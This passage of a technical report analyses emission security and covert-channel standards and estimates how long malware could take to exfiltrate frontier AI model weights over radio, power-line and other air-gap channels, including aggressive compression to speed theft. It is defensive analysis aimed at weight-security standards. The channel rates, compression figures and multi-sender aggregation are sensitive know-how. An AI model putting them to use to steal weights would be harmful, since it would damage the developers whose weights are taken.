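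Kuhn and Anderson also used software for defence. *Soft Tempest*, their follow-up paper for a 1999 NATO symposium, described slightly blurring the letters on a screen by removing the top 30% of the frequencies in their shapes. Users barely noticed, but the text vanished from the eavesdropping receiver even when its antenna was right next to the monitor. The method protects only text that a trusted program draws, so it would not affect malware that draws its own pattern.

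### Red, black and the distance to the fence

In emission security, engineers call equipment that carries unencrypted secrets "red" and equipment that carries only encrypted or unclassified data "black". They keep the two apart because a red signal that leaks onto a black cable can leave the building with the legitimate traffic. They do this with filters, metal conduits, separate grounding and distance between cables. The NSA found that it had to test whole systems, because machines that did not leak individually could leak once connected.

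Any remaining emission weakens on its way to the edge of the controlled space, the area around the equipment where guards would notice an eavesdropper. Kuhn later outlined a civilian emission standard based on estimates of this loss and published data on radio noise. The arithmetic behind such a limit is simple in decibels:

S/N = E + G − L − N

An eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio rises with the strength of the emission at its source and with the improvement from the eavesdropper's antenna and signal processing. It falls with noise and with the signal loss over distance and through walls. The authority that sets the emission limit has to guess the best antenna and processing improvement an adversary could achieve, then choose a limit low enough to keep the signal unreadable.

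Zoning uses the same calculation to save money. Technicians measure the signal loss between a room and the edge of the controlled space, and equipment in rooms with high loss needs less protection. A wall that removes 6 dB has the same effect as doubling the distance, so a room 10 m from the fence behind such a wall counts as 20 m away. Anderson and Kuhn reported that by 1999 many systems of medium sensitivity were moving from shielded equipment to zoning.

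NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels, which depend on how close an adversary can get and how capable that adversary is, according to IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security*. The US memorandum NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92 has three equivalent levels. The table gives the distances that public descriptions usually give for each level and the signal loss in open space calculated from them.

| NATO level | US level | Closest assumed eavesdropper | Extra loss compared with 1 m |
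|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | About 1 m, such as the next room | None |
| B | II | About 20 m | 26 dB |
| C | III | About 100 m | 40 dB |

The steps of 26 and 14 dB agree fairly well with Anderson and Kuhn's rule that 10 to 20 dB of protection corresponds to about one zone.

Sites that cannot keep eavesdroppers at a distance can put the equipment in a shielded room. The CIA built the first room that was both soundproof and electrically shielded. The NSA then wrote two specifications for such rooms and persuaded other agencies to install a handful, including two in Moscow. The NSA's current public specification, NSA 94-106 of 1994, requires about 100 dB of attenuation over most of the radio range up to 10 GHz. It requires much less for low-frequency magnetic fields, about 20 dB at 1 kHz, the lowest frequency it covers.

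NSA 94-106 is unclassified, but IEEE notes that the US government keeps most equipment emission limits and test procedures classified and has heavily redacted the test standards it has released. The forerunners of today's standards, NACSIM 5100A in the United States and AMSG 720B in NATO, were also classified. Kuhn and Anderson understood AMSG 720B to require about 100 dB of shielding, and reported that Germany kept even the names of its standards secret. Anderson and Kuhn urged NATO to publish at least the standards for zoned equipment, so that commercial manufacturers could build to them.

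### Whether the limits hold back malware

The official US definition of TEMPEST covers the "investigation, study, and control of *unintentional* compromising emanations" (emphasis added), but a covert channel is intentional. This difference affects every term of the formula above.

Malware can reduce the attenuation L only by choosing a frequency that the walls block poorly. A shield or a hundred metres of guarded ground weakens a deliberate signal by as many decibels as an accidental one at the same frequency. TrojPix's signal was about 15 dB above the noise at 20 m, in a band 20 MHz wide. Adding 100 dB of shielding would put it 85 dB below the noise, where the Shannon–Hartley formula gives a capacity of about 0.09 bit/s. Moving the receiver to 2 m from the cable, just outside the shield, would raise the capacity to about 9 bit/s. No real receiver would reach even these rates, so a good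 shielded room practically stops this channel.

Shields deteriorate, however. Anderson and Kuhn describe a shielded product that gave off a clear signal until the manufacturer took it apart, cleaned its gaskets with alcohol and carefully reassembled it. Boak mentions that the Navy left the door of one shielded computer room open most of the time. With only 60 dB of shielding, the capacity at 20 m would be about 900 bit/s.

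Limits on E restrain malware less reliably. Kuhn and Anderson inferred from published patents that testers look for a correlation between the signal inside a device and the signals they pick up outside. A strong emission that reveals nothing about the data might therefore pass, such as the steady radio tone of a memory clock, which BitJabber used to send data. The real tests may also limit such tones, but outsiders cannot check this because the procedures are classified. Even if they do, they would need to include software that tries to emit as much as possible to restrain malware reliably.

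The tests may also miss retroreflectors. Kuhn and Anderson understood that some standards covered only signals that originate inside the device, within a fixed range of frequencies. One reader told them that he had extracted data from US-certified equipment by aiming a 10 GHz beam at it. They give no further details of this anecdote, but it is consistent with how these implants work.

Malware has its greatest advantage in G, because it can repeat a message as often as necessary. A passive eavesdropper gets only the repetition that the equipment provides, though screens provide a lot. In *Improved Video Eavesdropping using Pixel Clock Tracking and Complex-Domain Averaging*, O'Connell and Kuhn combined 800 frames from a Raspberry Pi's HDMI cable, which ideally improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 29 dB. A sensible limit for monitors already allows for this, so repetition gives malware less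 additional advantage there.

An emission limit that makes ordinary processing unreadable to an eavesdropper can still allow a slow covert channel. Malware could transmit an encryption key repeatedly for hours, while a key that passes through memory once gives a passive eavesdropper only one chance to read it. Malware can also send more slowly, and at the same power, dropping from 1 Mbit/s to 1 bit/s increases the energy per bit by 60 dB. If a limit kept the signal at the fence 40 dB below the noise in a 20 MHz band, the theoretical capacity would still be about 2.9 kbit/s, and at 60 dB below it would be 29 bit/s.

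Some slow signals fall outside the limits. *ODINI* sent data by magnetic field below 50 Hz, far under the lowest frequency in NSA 94-106. In the 1950s the NSA found that the voltage on a cipher machine's power line changed with the number of rotors moving. The agency tried to hide this with different batteries and motor generators, with little success. PowerHammer now produces the same effect on purpose to send data.

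Controlled space also protects only against eavesdroppers outside it, but a phone on the same desk can receive many covert channels. The NSA found that a sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled the recording, so the danger came from microphones in the same room, such as a telephone left off the hook. A site that relies on distance therefore also has to control what people carry in.

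### Federal policy and voting machines in 2026

In March 2026 Senator Wyden's office (2026) published a memorandum on TEMPEST from the US Congressional Research Service (CRS). CRS worked from unclassified sources and found no uniform federal policy for limiting these emissions. A national policy from 1981 made each agency head responsible, but CRS could not tell how far it still applies. The 2001 version of the federal standard for cryptographic modules mentioned TEMPEST, but the 2019 version does not. No federal law deals comprehensively with TEMPEST risks in consumer products.

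Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown sent the memorandum to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and asked it to investigate whether the government's defences work and what it would cost to add countermeasures to phones and computers. GAO's last review, *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), estimated that the Defense Department was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the problem and found that the department had not issued a regulation to carry out the national policy.

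CRS suggests that cloud computing helps, because data centers are set apart and hardened, and many machines running at once mask one another's emissions. The distance and hardening should help against malware too, but masking is less dependable. When NSA engineers drove a van away from a building with dozens of machines running, most of the signals had faded by 600 feet, but they could still read one automatic typewriter's signal. Malware can also deliberately make its signal stand out, as Shao and colleagues' power-line signal did among more than 30 other computers.

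The memorandum also recommends encryption, which protects data in storage and in transit. But a screen has to show data unencrypted for people to read it, and malware on the machine can take data before it is encrypted. CRS adds that ordinary hacking makes this kind of eavesdropping unnecessary except in unusual circumstances, and an air gap is one of them.

Three Brazilian studies from 2026 tested passive eavesdropping on a screen where secrecy matters to everyone, that of the country's electronic voting machine. All three used ordinary monitors that displayed the official voting interface, not real machines. Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz (2026), in *Demo*, pointed out that the authorities make an eavesdropper's work easier. They publish the screen's specifications and an online simulator of the interface, the display is simple and has high contrast, and the ban on other electronics in the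 polling station removes interference. (They call theirs the first such study of an officially adopted voting system, but researchers had analysed radio leaks from the Dutch Nedap machine in 2007.)

Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking*, put a television antenna about 45 cm from the monitor, behind a masonry wall. After about 10 seconds spent finding a usable frequency, they could read the candidate's number live. An accomplice who watched the queue could tell the eavesdropper whose vote it was. Hyeda and colleagues propose admitting voters in groups and shuffling the order within each group, which would prevent votes from being linked to individual voters without changing the machine.

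Brito, Teodoro and colleagues (2026), in *Do Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks Threaten Electronic Polling Stations?*, read the screen from about 1 m away through a wall, and from less than half a metre without one. The picture became illegible at greater distances or through more walls. The specification for newer voting machines requires protection that makes such an attack infeasible beyond half a metre. Hyeda and colleagues plan to apply to test a real machine at the electoral authority's next public security test, which they expect in 2027.

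Malware sends data much further from similar cables, and TrojPix's signal still carried data at 120 m. Part of the difference comes from better receiving equipment, and the rest from the malware, which shapes its signal for the receiver and adds error correction, while an ordinary screen does neither. A safe distance that a laboratory measured with a passive eavesdropper can therefore be much too short for a computer running malware.

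## Data-rate thresholds for covert channels in security evaluations

TEMPEST standards limit how strongly equipment may radiate. Evaluators of secure operating systems have instead tried to limit how many bits per second a covert channel can carry, as Lampson suggested for customers who could accept some leakage. The best-known limits come from the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book, which the department published in 1983 and made a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985.

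The Orange Book ranked systems from division D, the lowest, to class A1, the highest. Its upper classes were meant for computers that held secrets at several classification levels, where a program working on Top Secret files might pass them to a program whose user lacked the clearance. Access rules cannot fully prevent this because, as Millen (1987) pointed out, a computer has sources of information other than the files the rules protect. A program can learn something even from the error message it receives when denied access to a file.

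### Finding, measuring and handling a channel

A system's developer did the covert channel analysis, and an evaluation team checked it. From class B2 upwards, developers had to search for storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read. Class B3 added timing channels, in which one program affects how quickly the system responds to another, and A1 required formal mathematical methods. The National Computer Security Center (1993), a branch of the NSA, explained the procedure in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (NCSC-TG-030).

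Developers look for anything that programs share, along with one operation that changes it and another that reveals the change. In most versions of UNIX, between ten and forty operations can alter or reveal a typical shared item. Developers then work out how a sender and receiver would use each combination in practice, because some combinations are unusable.

One of the center's examples is a table of files in use on Secure Xenix, a hardened version of UNIX. The sender fills the table to send a one and leaves room to send a zero. The receiver then tries to open a file and fails if the table is full. On an IBM PS/2, setting a bit, reading it and switching between sender and receiver took about 21 milliseconds on average, so the channel could carry about 47 bit/s.

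Evaluators have to estimate the highest rate the channel could reach, so they assume that there is no noise, that no other programs are running and that the sender and receiver lose no time synchronising. Other programs can reduce the real rate by up to about 75%, but an attacker may find the machine idle. Research on air-gap channels usually reports the rate a team achieved, which can be far lower. Under the evaluators' rule, the figure for TrojPix at 20 m would be closer to its theoretical capacity of 100 Mbit/s than to the measured 8.1 Mbit/s.

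The best rate also depends on the code. On another Secure Xenix channel, a zero took about 0.45 seconds and a one about 3.03 seconds. Equal numbers of each give 0.57 bit/s, but a sender can do better by choosing a code that uses the quick symbol more often. If we ignore small delays when the symbol changes, the capacity C is the solution of

2^(−0.45 C) + 2^(−3.03 C) = 1

which is about 0.75 bit/s, with roughly four zeros for every one. The center gives 0.512 bit/s for this channel, but that must be a mistake, because a maximum cannot be lower than the rate of one particular mix. Solving the center's own equation, which includes the small delays, gives 0.74 bit/s.

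Once developers know the rate, they can remove the channel, slow it down or audit it:

- **Removing** a channel usually means that programs at different security levels stop sharing something. Each level can have its own part of the memory, for example, but some of it then sits unused.
- **Slowing** a channel means adding noise or delay. A method called "fuzzy time" randomises the clock that programs see, and it slowed a VAX computer by only 5% to 6%. Developers can also delay the error message for a full table, which ordinary programs rarely encounter.
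- **Auditing** leaves the channel open but records its use, so that administrators can catch the users. The records cannot show what leaked if the sender encrypted it, and innocent programs often use the same operations.

Auditing would work poorly against most physical channels. In a log of system calls, for example, PowerHammer's sender would look like any other program that does a lot of arithmetic.

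### The Orange Book's numbers

The Orange Book required covert channel analysis, but its data-rate thresholds are recommendations. They appear in its eighth section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*.

| Highest data rate of the channel | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bit/s | "High", and inappropriate in a system that claims to be secure |
| 1 to 100 bit/s | Reduce where practical, and be able to audit |
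| 0.1 to 1 bit/s | Acceptable in most settings, but be able to audit where possible |
| Below 0.1 bit/s | No action |

The department chose 100 bit/s because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It thought a system hardly deserved to be called secure if it could leak information at the normal output rate of a common device. It set the 1 bit/s limit because slower channels were deeply built into shared systems and removing them would have hurt performance. Auditing them would hurt performance less, so the department asked for the ability to audit channels faster than one bit in ten seconds.

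None of these reasons concerns the secrets themselves. The National Computer Security Center wrote in 1993 that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit/s were "not justified based on any specific policy". It also interpreted the guideline more strictly than the original wording, recommending that developers eliminate channels above 0.1 bit/s wherever possible and slow the rest to 1 bit/s or less. However, the Orange Book required only that a system be able to audit storage channels, so an administrator could leave auditing off.

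The department designed its scale for programs on one machine, but it gives some idea of how the physical channels compare. COVID-bit's 1,000 bit/s would count as high. *ODINI*'s magnetic signal, at 1 bit/s from a metre away, is at the acceptable limit. BitWhisper's heat channel is far below the rate that would have required auditing.

### Why a rate needs a payload and a time

The table shows how much data each threshold lets through if a channel runs without interruption.

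| Data rate | In a day | In a year | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bit/s | 1.1 kB | 394 kB | 43 minutes |
| 1 bit/s | 10.8 kB | 3.9 MB | 4 minutes |
| 100 bit/s | 1.1 MB | 394 MB | 2.6 seconds |

The Orange Book rates covert channels above 100 bit/s as high-bandwidth, but at 100 bit/s a one-terabyte file would take about 2,500 years to leak, so such a channel poses little threat to a file that size. The book considers rates below 1 bit/s acceptable in most environments, although a channel running at 1 bit/s would leak a 256-bit encryption key in just over four minutes, before anyone had time to react.

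The National Computer Security Center used two examples to show that the acceptable bandwidth of a covert channel depends on the data it could leak. In one, a system that processes 10,000 satellite images of crops contains a 10,000 bit/s channel. Each image takes about 200 seconds to leak, so an attacker gets 18 an hour, or less than 0.2% of the collection. The center considered this threat negligible, partly because an audit would probably catch a channel that had to run for so long. In the other, a system generates 64-bit keys that are valid for about eight hours. A 0.1 bit/s channel would leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the center suggested a limit of 0.002 bit/s.

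The two limits differ by a factor of five million. The lower one is about the top speed of BitWhisper, which sends data as heat between two PCs, so even that channel could leak such a key too quickly.

The satellite example is less reassuring than the center suggests. It assumes all the images are equally valuable, but an attacker who knew which 18 mattered could leak those within an hour. Without effective auditing, the whole collection would leak in 24 days.

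Both examples use the same simple rule:

R = S / T

The highest tolerable data rate is R = S/T, where S is the smallest amount of data whose loss would do serious harm, and T is how long the data must stay secret or how long the channel could run before somebody stopped it. For a 64-bit key that must stay secret for eight hours, R is 0.0022 bit/s. For a one-terabyte file that must stay secret for a year, R is about 254 kbit/s. A threshold therefore means little without a specified amount of data and time.

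T is the hardest to estimate. Carrara approached it by calculating how much data a sender can leak before an observer detects the channel, which gives a total instead of a rate. The center also warned about "transient" channels, which pass a fixed amount of data and then disappear, so the amount might matter even though the rate hardly does.

The data rates of separate channels can also add up. The Orange Book did not ask developers to consider this, although the center advised them to. A hundred parallel channels of 0.9 bit/s would each be acceptable, but together they would carry 90 bit/s.

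### The Common Criteria and the NIST controls

Canada also wrote evaluation criteria, and France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote a joint set. *The covert channel problem* (1996) lists both and notes that many systems still had covert channels despite all this guidance. These criteria and the Orange Book later merged into the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of computer products.

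Version 2 of the Common Criteria had separate requirements for covert channel analysis. At the top three of its seven assurance levels, developers had to search for channels, estimate their capacity and describe the worst way an attacker could exploit each one. Version 3.1, published in 2006, dropped these requirements and made covert channels part of the general search for vulnerabilities. Developers can still promise to keep a particular kind of illicit flow below a maximum capacity, but they choose that maximum themselves.

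NIST takes a similar approach in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under control SC-31, an organisation looks for possible covert storage and timing channels and estimates the maximum data rate of each. Optional additions cover testing which channels an attacker could exploit, reducing their rates to values the organisation sets, and measuring the rates in the system's operating environment. SC-31 is in none of NIST's three standard baselines, so even systems rated "high" do not need it by default.

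PE-19 covers information that leaks through electromagnetic emissions, and it is not in the baselines either. Its enhancement, PE-19(1), requires organisations to follow the national policies on emission security for the category or classification of their information. This is little help to a company with extremely valuable but unclassified model weights, because the government keeps most of the relevant limits secret. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US policy institute, found in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that current standards rarely recommend sufficient emission controls outside classified sites.

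Splitting the problem between two controls also leaves a gap. Analysts who follow SC-31 look for programs that signal to one another inside the system, and those who follow PE-19 examine electromagnetic emissions. Neither group is clearly required to assess how fast malware could send data through a fan or a power supply's hum.

### A cap on everything that leaves

Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest level on a scale for protecting model weights that RAND, a US research organisation, published in 2024. It is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary version 0.1 that adds to the NIST catalogue. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

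The draft puts every machine with direct access to protected weights into a "Weight Enclave", an isolated group of systems in one facility, inside a larger air-gapped network. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits the total rate at which data can leave. This turns the Orange Book's method round. An evaluator who sets a limit for each covert channel first has to find them all, but the enclave's limiter slows down an openly copied file and a file disguised as ordinary output by the same amount, whether or not anybody notices the theft. (Patterns in the timing of packets could carry a little extra data, unless the limiter sends everything at fixed intervals.)

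Thiergart and colleagues write that this "assumes covered models are substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Covered models are those an organisation has decided to protect at this level. If the assumption fails, the organisation needs other controls.

Whether the limit of 254 kbit/s calculated above for a one-terabyte file can hold depends on how people use the model. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and one token from a vocabulary of about 130,000 takes 17 bits. At that limit, the enclave could release about 15,000 tokens per second, which may be enough for a research group but not for a popular public service. A service that produced a million tokens per second would need 17 Mbit/s, and a thief who took over the whole link could copy the file in five and a half days.

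The draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its models to automate its own AI research, so its outputs can be fairly small. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing them further by removing the model's intermediate reasoning and combining results before they leave. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft sets no number for the cap and lists the right value as an open question.

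For facilities that mainly serve model outputs, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes strict partitioning, formally verified protocols between the parts, and data diodes, which pass data in only one direction.

A cap based on the size of the weights does not protect smaller secrets. At 254 kbit/s, a 256-bit key would leak in about a thousandth of a second. Thiergart and colleagues handle keys separately by requiring AI accelerators to store them in a secure component that the host computer cannot read. The draft also lists research and software among the assets to protect, and these can be far smaller than a model.

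### Emissions that bypass the cap

The limiter controls only what passes through the network boundary. A radio signal from a cable inside the enclave bypasses it, so the draft relies on other measures for emissions. All of the network's hardware has to be in "Red Zones", rooms with radio shielding, conditioned power and soundproofed walls. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones there, which removes many of the receivers used in the experiments on sound and light. It allows windows only where safety codes require them, and those need shielding. The racks that process protected weights also need shielded enclosures that meet NSA 94-106.

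The draft sets no maximum data rate for emissions and does not include SC-31, though later versions may add SC-31, since this one covers only measures that take years to prepare. It also leaves open whether the racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or a reduced version, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share.

The rule R = S / T can help decide how much shielding the racks need. A signal like TrojPix's could in theory carry 900 bit/s through 60 dB of shielding, which would give an attacker 3.5 GB a year, or about 0.35% of a one-terabyte file. A reduced shielding specification might therefore protect the weights from a single sender, but it would not protect keys, which are small enough to leak quickly at 900 bit/s.

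MIRI's proposed limit of a few kilobits per second would cover what the SL5 cap leaves out, and MIRI argues that the cost of manufacturing the components is no obstacle. But the limit applies to each rack or group of racks, so it would need to depend on how many there are. If malware in 1,000 racks sent different parts of the weights at 1 kbit/s each, and the attacker could receive all the signals, the total would be 1 Mbit/s, or 3.9 terabytes a year.

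## How long it would take to send out a frontier model's weights

Model weights are unusually large for something so valuable, and the people who protect them count on this. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on advice from 21 security experts, calls them "uniquely defensible assets" because nobody can memorise a terabyte-scale file and it is hard to smuggle out unnoticed. Applied to the channels in the earlier sections, the argument has four premises:

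1. The weights of a frontier model make a very large file.
2. A covert physical channel out of an isolated machine is slow.
3. The attacker has to finish before somebody notices, or before the model stops being worth stealing.
4. The attacker can neither shrink the file nor add up many channels.

### The size of the file

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so the most reliable figures come from open-weight models, which anyone can download. The French developer Mistral (2026) says its Mistral Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters, plus 1.6 billion for the part that processes images. The weights have been on the Hugging Face website since 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

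A parameter is one learned number, and its size on disk depends on how precisely the developer stores it:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Mistral Large 4 takes up 2.1 TB at 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for training. It takes up 1.05 TB at 8 bits and about 525 GB at 4 bits. Many developers now publish weights at 8 bits. For example, vLLM's guide to running a smaller Mistral model, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, describes a file almost entirely at 8 bits, so the model's 119 billion parameters take up roughly 119 GB.

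Mistral also gives a much lower figure of 52 billion "active" parameters. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of its network into 128 experts and uses only four of them, plus one shared expert, for each token. The next token may need a different four, so a thief has to take them all. (Leaving out some experts would shrink the file, at an unknown cost in quality.)

The closest thing to a first-hand figure for a closed model comes from *So you think you can airgap? (No.)*, a talk at BSides San Francisco by Edher (2026), an infrastructure and security engineer at Anthropic. An online summary of the talk describes the weights of Claude, Anthropic's model, as "multi-terabyte". An AI seems to have written at least part of the summary, so the phrase may not be Edher's own, and it could describe a 2 TB file or a 9 TB one.

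Outsiders' estimates fall in the same range. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that a model like GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. MIRI writes that the accelerators in one modern rack have enough memory for more than two copies of the largest frontier models. Nvidia's current racks have about 20 TB of accelerator memory, which would put those models below 10 TB, but MIRI gives no source for its claim. One terabyte is therefore fairly low for a frontier model, and the times below grow in proportion to model size.

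### Transfer times

The times in the table are the file size divided by data rates from the earlier sections. The table also includes a 70 GB file, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each.

| Data rate | Channel | 1 TB | 70 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s | Magnetic field of a server, 1 m away | 254,000 years | 18,000 years |
| 1 kbit/s | Desktop's own power cable | 254 years | 18 years |
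| 5 kbit/s | Leakage that MIRI would tolerate | 51 years | 3.5 years |
| 21.6 kbit/s | Video cable to a LoRa receiver | 11.7 years | 300 days |
| 100 kbit/s | Memory, through a wall | 2.5 years | 65 days |
| 300 kbit/s | Memory, antenna beside the computer | 309 days | 22 days |
| 2 Mbit/s | Video cable, complete files | 46 days | 3.2 days |
| 8.1 Mbit/s | Video cable, peak rate | 11.4 days | 19 hours |

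The fastest channel in the table is about eight million times faster than the slowest. Sending the weights by heat, sound, vibration or slow magnetic fields would take so long that none of the objections below make a practical difference. With the fastest radio channels, the size of the file alone gives a defender a few weeks.

### Whether a server could keep up these rates

An attacker could use the video-cable rates of 2 and 8.1 Mbit/s only after moving the file from the servers to a workstation. Operators can notice a terabyte crossing the internal network much more easily than a faint radio signal, and a limit on such transfers would stop the file before it reached the cable. TrojPix stops whenever somebody touches the mouse or keyboard. If it ran for only eight hours a night, sending the file would take 139 days instead of 46.

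The tests were short, too. A terabyte is 100,000 of Zhang and colleagues' 10 MB test files in a row.

The memory channel is the fastest one that uses an emitter every server has. At 300 kbit/s its error rate is 0.94%, which would leave 75 billion wrong bits in a terabyte, so the sender would have to add error correction. Ideal correction would use about 8% of the channel's capacity and lengthen the transfer from 309 days to 334.

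The receiver also has to keep working for all that time, and somebody might move the antenna or unplug the recorder. The sender can allow for such gaps by spreading redundant data over the whole file, so that the attacker can rebuild the weights from any large enough share of the packets. A receiver that worked half the time could then still collect enough packets, in about twice the time.

Distance is the harder problem. Through a metal case, the memory signal was usable only up to about 3 m, so the antenna would have to be inside the machine hall. Somebody who can leave an antenna beside a rack and come back for the recording may also be able to carry out a memory card, and one 1 TB card a day amounts to about 93 Mbit/s. Searches at the door would make it harder to carry out the card, but also to bring in the antenna.

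Malware on one unmodified server would take most of a year at best to send out a terabyte, with a receiver a few metres away. If it had to use the server's power circuits, at a kilobit or a few per second, it would take many decades. Planted hardware could cut the time to days, because some purpose-built links run at megabits per second.

### Compressing the weights

Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply. Brown and colleagues put the limit for this kind of compression at about 4×, or 4 bits per parameter, if the model must stay close to the original. A thief may be able to compress the weights further, because the stolen copy doesn't have to run fast in compressed form and can need expensive repairs before it works.

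One compression method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the number of the most similar entry in a shared list. It then applies the same step to the remaining error, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds approximate weights and trains them briefly to recover the lost quality.

The team tested the method on two small models and measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

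| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9× | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9× | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6× | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3× | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1× | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | about 10.5× | 48.5% |

The 16× compression that Brown and colleagues report with little loss is their 1.15-bit result, which is about 14×. An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, had already claimed up to 16×. The 1.15-bit model's exam score fell by only 1.6 points. On ordinary web text, however, it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average than the original did, which suggests more damage than the exam score does.

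The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse. Compressing it about tenfold lowered its score by 22 points, and at 3 bits the special method scored no better than an existing one. Brown and colleagues retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, compared with a billion for the smaller one, so we can't tell whether its size or the shorter retraining caused the difference. A state that had stolen a frontier model could do much more retraining than either model received. A billion tokens was about 0.01% of the text that Alibaba used to train Qwen2.

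The abstract's upper figure of 100× rests mostly on Llama-3-70B, which Brown and colleagues say might compress 160×, to 0.1 bits per parameter. They did not run the compressed model. They measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which barely grew. This is weak evidence, because if a model's weights are all close to zero, replacing them all with zero also gives a small squared difference but makes the model useless. For independent, normally distributed numbers, the best possible code at 0.1 bits per number leaves 87% of their variance as error. Real weights have some structure that a good code can exploit, but testing the 160× claim requires running the compressed model.

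Exam scores may also understate how much compression hurts performance on the long tasks that make frontier models valuable. As a hypothetical example, if compression lowered a model's chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, its chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake would fall from 82% to 13%.

A terabyte for a model of about a trillion parameters assumes 8 bits per parameter. Compressing "16×" from 16 bits therefore makes that file only 8 times smaller, because the terabyte figure already includes the reduction from 16 bits to 8. The table applies different precisions to Mistral Large 4's 1.05 trillion parameters.

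| Bits per parameter | File size | At 1 kbit/s | At 21.6 kbit/s | At 300 kbit/s | At 2 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.1 TB | 532 years | 25 years | 648 days | 97 days |
| 8 | 1.05 TB | 266 years | 12 years | 324 days | 49 days |
| 4 | 525 GB | 133 years | 6.2 years | 162 days | 24 days |
| 1 | 131 GB | 33 years | 1.5 years | 41 days | 6 days |
| 0.1 (untested) | 13 GB | 3.3 years | 56 days | 4 days | 15 hours |

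A defender should assume that an attacker can compress the weights to 4 bits each, because ordinary tools already do this, and should treat 1 bit as possible. At 1 bit per weight, sending the model would take six weeks over the memory channel and less than a week over the video cable. The kilobit-per-second channels would still need decades.

Brown and colleagues also tried to make a model harder to compress by training it so that its weights resembled one another less. This made compression only 3% to 10% harder, and the measurements were noisy. The attacker also needs computing power and storage on the infected servers to find the list of entries, and somebody might notice. Brown and colleagues think an attacker could hide this by working on one piece of the model at a time.

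### Many machines at once

A company that serves a popular model runs copies of it on many servers, and malware on each could send a different part of the weights. Whether this multiplies the data rate depends on whether the signals share a path.

The data rates of separate paths add up. MIRI gives the example of a group of eight racks whose power supply has 64 cables. Commercial power filters made for emission security still let low-frequency signals through, and MIRI assumes a usable band of 10 kHz on each cable. The Shannon–Hartley formula then gives 10 kbit/s per cable if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 67 kbit/s if it is 20 dB stronger. Together, the 64 cables could carry between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s, enough to send a terabyte in 145 days at the lower rate or 22 days at the higher.

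Those are theoretical ceilings, and MIRI notes that real devices never quite reach them. At the 100 bit/s that PowerHammer got from an ordinary server, 64 cables would carry 6.4 kbit/s and take about 40 years to send a terabyte. The attacker would also need a sensor on every cable, or one sensor further along the line, where the signals merge and the noise is much greater.

Radio signals from neighbouring servers usually do share a path. If n independent senders use one band and arrive equally strong at one receiver, their total capacity is

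C = B log₂(1 + n S/N)

where S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single sender. The table works this out for a 20 MHz band.

| Senders | Each 20 dB above the noise | Each 20 dB below the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 Mbit/s | 290 kbit/s |
| 10 | 199 Mbit/s | 2.8 Mbit/s |
| 100 | 266 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s |
| 1,000 | 332 Mbit/s | 69 Mbit/s |

A thousand strong senders together carry only 2.5 times as much data as one. But with weak senders, the total grows almost in proportion to their number until their combined signal is about as strong as the noise, so a shield that makes one server's signal very weak may not be enough for a whole hall. To reach these totals, the receiver would have to separate overlapping signals, which nobody has demonstrated for a covert channel. Practical senders are also far less efficient than the formula allows. BitJabber's fastest setting used nearly all of a 25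 MHz band to send 300 kbit/s, so two such servers side by side would have to take turns, and their total would stay at 300 kbit/s.

Several receivers, each close to a different rack, would avoid the overlap, but the attacker would have to hide all of them and collect what they record. Combining different kinds of channel hardly helps, because the fastest one carries almost all of the data. Adding a 1 kbit/s power signal and a 10 bit/s sound signal to a 300 kbit/s radio signal gives 301 kbit/s.

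Infecting more machines creates more chances of discovery each day but shortens the transfer. One server sending at 300 kbit/s needs 309 days for a terabyte. Ten servers on separate paths need 31 days each, or about 309 machine-days in total. If every infected machine carries the same independent daily risk of discovery, the attacker finishes ten times sooner with the same overall chance of getting caught. Splitting the work reduces only the risks that grow with elapsed time, such as a search finding the receiver or the model going out of date.

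### How long the attacker has

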